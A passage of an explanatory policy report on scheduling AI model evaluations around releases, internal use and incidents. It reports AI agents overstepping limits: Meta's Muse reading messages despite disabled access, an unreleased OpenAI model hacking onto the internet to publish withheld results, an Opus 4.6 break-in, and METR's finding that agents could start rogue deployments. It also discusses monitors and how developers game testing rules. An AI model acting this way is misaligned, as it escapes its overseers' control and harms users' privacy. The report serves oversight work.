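More problems appeared once people used Muse every day. In September, a columnist for *Inc.* complained that it had copied 187,000 lines of his messages from his Mac although he had turned off its full disk access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse, el agente de IA, accedió a mensajes y datos sensibles* (2026). By November, Muse had more than 10 million downloads. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts from that month in which employees said the agent had sent them bank balances that weren't theirs and a reminder about a private message on the encrypted messaging service Signal.

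Meta called these isolated incidents and said that the model had made up many of the strange messages and that it had already fixed the problem. Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people. Meta also told Ars Technica that employees use different versions from the public, so their reports don't measure how often customers had such problems. But some losses were real. One employee reported that Muse had enrolled a dog in an insurance plan for $888 a month instead of $200.

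The access to Signal is better documented, because Reuters reproduced it with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On an Android phone, Muse read the messages through its permission to see notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and Apple's accessibility tools. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

Apple closed the route on the Mac with a system update in the week of the Reuters report, about ten weeks after the launch. Google said it was considering changes to Android, which still had no fix when the report appeared. The delay had given Meta five months to work on its own product, but closing the route depended on the companies that control the devices.

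## How could evaluations be scheduled to match releases?

Meta held Muse back for five months and still released it with serious flaws, so adding time just before a release isn't always enough. An evaluation can also start when a developer saves a checkpoint, before staff begin to use a model, on a fixed date, or after an incident. Existing rules mostly measure time from the release or the incident.

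### The deadlines that already exist

The table separates duties to test a model from duties to hand over or publish results and duties to report incidents.

| Duty | Rule | What is due, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Test | EU Code (voluntary) | A full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, with at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations |
| Test | AEF-1 standard (voluntary) | At least 20 business days, "often necessary" for substantially novel systems |
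| Test | US presidential order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Government access up to 30 days before release |
| Test | White House accord, September 2026 (voluntary) | Internal controls, audits and outside evaluations |
| Test | Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits from 2028 |
| Hand over or publish results | EU Code | A report on the model to the EU's AI Office by the day it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions |
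| Hand over or publish results | EU Code | An updated report at least every six months for a developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
| Hand over or publish results | California SB 53 | A public report by the day a new frontier model comes out, and a summary of risks from internal use to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report incidents | EU Code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
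| Report incidents | California SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Report incidents | New York RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

The California deadlines come from SB 53 as the state's governor signed it in September 2025. The New York deadline comes from the New York governor's announcement when she signed that state's law three months later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies and has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

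Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the 20 business days cover adapting an evaluation to the model, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. The passage doesn't specify which checkpoint starts the count, so a developer could argue that time with an early version is enough. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside testers, makes a narrower claim. In the sentence miclchen quotes from it, 20 business days are often necessary for substantially new systems, which leaves room for shorter tests of small updates.

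The American arrangements are looser. "Up to 30 days" reads as a maximum, so a company that gives the government access for one day seems to comply. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still hadn't published the framework behind the reviews a month after finalising it. Companies don't have to release the results or even disclose that they took part.

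The White House accord creates no legal duty. It is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Six companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also accepted audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

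The most precise deadlines in the table therefore concern incidents, when the harm may already have happened. The rules on testing are mostly voluntary, and none clearly guarantees outsiders a minimum number of days with the version customers will get. The deadline for the EU report mainly helps the regulator. Developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and there is no deadline for publishing it.

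### A minimum window before release

A law could forbid a release until outside testers have had the final checkpoint for 20 business days. Findings that need more hours of testing, such as a jailbreak that takes an expert two weeks, would then arrive earlier. METR had a reliable checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two days before its first draft. Under this law, it would have had four weeks.

With a minimum testing period, customers would get each model later, but not necessarily fewer models. If testers now have 14 days and the minimum is 28, every release moves back by two weeks. The developer can train the next model in the meantime, so the interval between releases can stay the same.

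Testers would need more staff to keep up with releases. A team that spends four weeks on each model can cover only two developers that each release a model every eight weeks, and it would have no time left to build new tests. METR already skips some releases for lack of staff.

Testing capabilities first and safeguards later would reduce the delay. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, describes a common process in which companies first assess what a model can do and then assess their safeguards. It suggests that outsiders can support both steps. Testers could examine capabilities on an earlier checkpoint, then use the final weeks to test the safeguards and repeat a few capability tests on the finished version.

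Shared, accepted methods could save further time because testers could start on the first day without negotiating what to test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union to develop internationally recognised ways of evaluating advanced AI.

The main objection is that the rule protects customers while the company's own staff use the model without waiting. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the concern that a longer window could even widen the gap between what the company has and what the public can examine.

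### A wait before staff use the model

annawang proposes a minimum waiting period that starts earlier. Whenever a developer saves a checkpoint that it may want to use, it sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Staff may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. The period would start at 10 calendar days and might rise to 90, because problems with long tasks, memory and groups of agents take longer to appear.

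The rule would apply to a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a certain level of capability would not have to wait. A developer that wrongly claimed to be exempt would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

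Training could continue throughout. annawang considered pausing the next checkpoint's training as well, but that would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research on better methods would also continue during the pause, and developers could apply it all at once when training resumed.

With a wait of this kind, findings about a model's tendencies could arrive before its first real use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was instructed to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model over safety concerns. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who weren't passengers.

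The drawback for the company is that its staff have to use an older model for longer. Ten days is short compared with the delay in another proposal that annawang quotes. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has discussed allowing AI research only with models trained at least nine months earlier. Under that rule, OpenAI's researchers would be between three and four flagships behind at the company's recent pace of one every 75 days.

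The strongest objection to a ten-day wait comes from experience with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal use missed the model's worst behaviour, which appeared only when staff gave it real work. A ten-day wait would have left more time for long test sessions, but if the behaviour had still not appeared, staff would have discovered it nine days later. The extra days help only if testers use them to imitate real work, which has proved difficult.

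Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposes instead that companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for their own research. He estimates that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index. The best models had been gaining about 12.5 points a year on Epoch AI's index. If the index in Brinton's estimate works the same way, a 5-point lead is almost five months of progress.

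His rule would let outsiders examine the models that companies use to build newer ones, and wouldn't cost the companies much revenue. But a developer could no longer learn from its researchers' use of a model before selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Tests during training

According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now evaluates models in three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model can advance. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to try to break out of the offline research systems. During training, it also checks whether monitors can still recognise misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

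The EU Code's lighter tests at trigger points can find a dangerous ability weeks before the final version of a model exists, while the developer can still change its training. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

Further training can make results from an early checkpoint outdated, and safeguards such as classifiers may not exist yet when it is tested. A clean early result therefore needs to be confirmed on the final checkpoint, but a worrying one is useful immediately.

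Automated tests are fast enough to repeat often. METR's standard set of about 1,000 runs takes roughly a day, so a developer could run something similar on every weekly checkpoint. People would still have to read some of the results. If a monitor flagged the same share of runs as it did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, they would have about 70 transcripts to check per checkpoint, or about 420 across six checkpoints.

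Testing every checkpoint also makes it more likely that a developer will release one that passed by luck. Suppose a checkpoint that ought to fail a test has a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints, the chance that at least one passes is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10), assuming the results are independent. The real chance may be lower because checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other. The developer can largely avoid the problem by testing the chosen checkpoint again with new questions.

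Automated tests also find only what testers already know to look for, so they would have missed GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI had no test for.

### Assessments by calendar and by company

An assessment can also cover everything a company uses during a given period, whether or not a release is near. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each on what METR could disclose, and then published a report on all four.

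METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered what the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them.

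This schedule lets outsiders examine models before any customer has them, as METR had been recommending since January 2025, without a launch date cutting their work short. The companies had to provide staff time and share confidential information.

The pilot covered evidence from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the results on 19 May, 64 days after that period ended. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.7 and given Mythos Preview to its partners. METR planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. OpenAI released four flagships between 16 March and late November, so a yearly or half-yearly assessment will miss some models while they are the newest.

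A company's own periodic reports can help between assessments. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report.

METR acknowledges that any company could have left the pilot without METR telling the public. It also acknowledges that it had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. A legal duty to take part would remove the option to leave quietly, but METR would still depend on the companies for good information.

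### Testers inside the company

Embedded evaluators can follow a model from training to retirement. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants them to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that US legislation include them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits.

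Anthropic's first arrangement began in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

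| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval necessary, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | As in tier 2 |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio is in the first. Evaluators in the second and third tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

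Embedded testers could shorten several lags. They can start testing as soon as a checkpoint exists, without waiting for access. They may also notice incidents sooner if they can read internal alerts. An outsider with a duty to report such alerts might have told OpenAI's leaders earlier about the warning signs that preceded the Hugging Face attack. But the outsider would have had to recognise that the signs were important, and OpenAI's own responders had not.

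The number of reviewers limits what they can find. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people each reading 50 runs a day would need 470 working days to read the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed in July. They have to rely on samples and automatic filters, so it matters whether they can choose these themselves.

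Keeping evaluators independent is also difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more open. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but argues that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised. Companies have good reason for some limits, because information that explains a risk can also reveal how to build a competing model.

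A four-level scale of AI Assurance Levels, published in January 2026, helps distinguish such arrangements. It ranges from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's pilot was closer to the bottom of the scale, since it covered one month and METR didn't design it to hold companies robustly to account. Embedded testing adds continuity but doesn't by itself protect against deception, because the company still controls the systems its evaluators get their evidence from.

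### Compulsory retests after release

Under the EU Code, developers update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe their case for its safety no longer holds. A serious incident, new tools or a better evaluation method can provide such grounds. They have to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". If they deliberately make a change that undermines the case, they have to complete a full new assessment before customers get the changed model.

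A stricter rule could require retests on fixed dates, for example one month after release and then every six months until the model is retired. This would limit how long a result can go unchecked. Retests would be most useful for checking findings that a model lacks an ability, and for catching old weaknesses that an update may have brought back.

Retesting would take more work as the number of models on sale grew. If each of the six flagships active in OpenAI's API in late November 2026 needed two retests a year and each retest took two weeks, one team would spend 24 weeks a year on OpenAI's models alone. Automated tests could do much of this work, and experts could examine only the models whose results had changed.

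A retest can't undo harm that has already happened, so it can only supplement tests before release.

### One invented developer, one model every eight weeks

Suppose a developer releases a hosted model every 56 days. Day 0 is the planned release date of one of these models.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −42 | The developer saves the first checkpoint worth testing |
| −28 | Staff begin to use the model for their own work |
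| −14 | The final version and its safeguards are ready, and outside testers get access |
| 0 | Planned release |
| 28 | Staff begin to use the next model |
| 56 | The next model comes out |

Testers need two days to discover the model's dangerous hacking skill, ten days to find a way past its finished safeguards, and 25 days to notice that it exceeds its instructions in long sessions. The hacking skill and the tendency to exceed instructions already exist in the first checkpoint. Testers look for all three weaknesses at the same time and work every day. A separate automated test for the hacking skill takes one day.

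| Schedule | Hacking skill found | Way past safeguards found | Tendency found | Staff start | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of the final version only | Day −12 | Day −4 | Day 11 | Day −28 | Day 0 |
| Minimum window of 28 days | Day −12 | Day −4 | Day 11 | Day −28 | Day 14 |
| Ten-day wait before internal use, with testing from day −28 | Day −26 | Day −4 | Day −3 | Day −18 | Day 0 |
| Testing from the first checkpoint, by staff or embedded outsiders | Day −40 | Day −4 | Day −17 | Day −28 | Day 0 |
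| Automated tests of every checkpoint | Day −41 | Day −13, if the method is already known | Not found | Day −28 | Day 0 |
| Calendar assessment that happens to begin on day 0 | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 25 | Day −28 | Day 0 |
| Retest that begins on day 28 | Day 30 | Day 38 | Day 53 | Day −28 | Day 0 |

If the developer tests only the final version, it learns of the skill and the bypass before customers get the model, but after staff have used it for more than two weeks. It learns of the tendency 11 days after the release. Staff start using the next model 17 days later, so the developer can at least test that model for the same tendency first.

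With the longer window, all three findings arrive before the release, but customers get the model two weeks later. The longer window does not help with the decision to let staff use the model. The ten-day wait helps with that decision, but only for the hacking skill. The wait would have to last at least 25 days for the tendency to be known before staff start using the model. With a 90-day wait, staff could first use the checkpoint on day 62, six days after its successor was due to come out.

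Combining earlier testing with later internal use works better in this example. If testing starts with the first checkpoint and staff wait until day −17 to use the model, the developer knows of the skill and the tendency before internal use and of the bypass before release. The release date doesn't move, and staff lose 11 days with the new model. But this works only if the tendency exists in the first checkpoint. If it emerges in the last weeks of training, testers of the final version again find it on day 11, and the developer would have to delay the release to know of it beforehand.

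The developer may not be able to repair the bypass by day 0, even if it is found on day −4. With a fix lag of 19 days, the upper estimate for Fable 5, the repair would be ready on day 15. The developer would have to postpone the release, restrict access or accept the exposure.

The calendar assessment could have begun on any other day. This developer releases three or four models in half a year, and only one or two of them would be the newest model during a four-week assessment. If the public report took as long as METR's, it would appear on day 92, 36 days after the next model's release and 20 days before the one after that.

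The retest would have found all three weaknesses before the next release if earlier tests had missed them, though it would have found the tendency only three days before. The retest is more useful for weaknesses that arise after day 0, which no earlier test could have found.

### How a developer could game the schedule

A developer could split one large improvement into several small ones to avoid a full evaluation. Under the EU Code, a model doesn't need outside testing if it is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Among other conditions, its scores on simple benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Suppose that margin is 2 points and each update gains 1.5. If the developer could compare every update with the one before, five updates would add 7.5 points without triggering outside testing.

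The Code largely prevents this, because a reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. The second update would be 3 points above the reference, so it would no longer qualify. annawang's rule has a similar protection, since developers compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait. Both rules still need a benchmark that isn't saturated.

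A developer can't avoid the Code's duties by calling a new model an update, because those duties depend on whether the model's abilities, tendencies or use have changed materially. But the developer is the first to judge whether they have, and outsiders often can't tell which version they are using. An auditor with access to the developer's records could compare the versions.

A developer could avoid the six-monthly update without intending to. The requirement applies only to a developer's most capable models, with an exception if a more capable one will follow within a month. The invented developer replaces its best model every 56 days, so the six-monthly update might never fall due. The AI Office would get a report on each new model, unless an exemption applied, but no regular updates on the older ones that customers can still buy. Tying the duty to how many people use a model would close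 this gap.

A developer might also give testers an unrepresentative checkpoint. A filed hash makes this easier to detect, because any change to the weights produces a different hash, so an auditor can confirm that the tested and released weights are identical. The hash does not cover classifiers, system prompts or tools, so the auditor would need a record of those too. Even a harmless correction to the weights would produce a new hash and restart the wait.

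A developer could avoid nearly all the inconvenience of the waiting period by filing a hash every day. After the first ten days, it would always have a checkpoint that had completed its wait, though testers might have spent only a few hours on it. Requiring a minimum amount of testing for each checkpoint that staff use would prevent such brief testing better than requiring a minimum number of days.

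Developers can also meet the formal requirements without serving their purpose. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps a separate one of its own, and he worries that a company could treat a legally required risk report as a formality. Under the EU Code, a developer may proceed without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. A developer could therefore offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, then proceed without one. The Code requires it to take the resulting uncertainty into account, but the developer makes that assessment itself.

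If the deadline for reporting an incident starts when a developer learns that its model was involved, the developer has a reason not to look. Even a five-day deadline of this kind would have let Anthropic report the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6 more than six months after it happened. A deadline that started at the incident itself would punish developers for incidents they couldn't have known about. Requiring developers to search their records of agent tests every month would be fairer, and it seems feasible, because Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting its July review.
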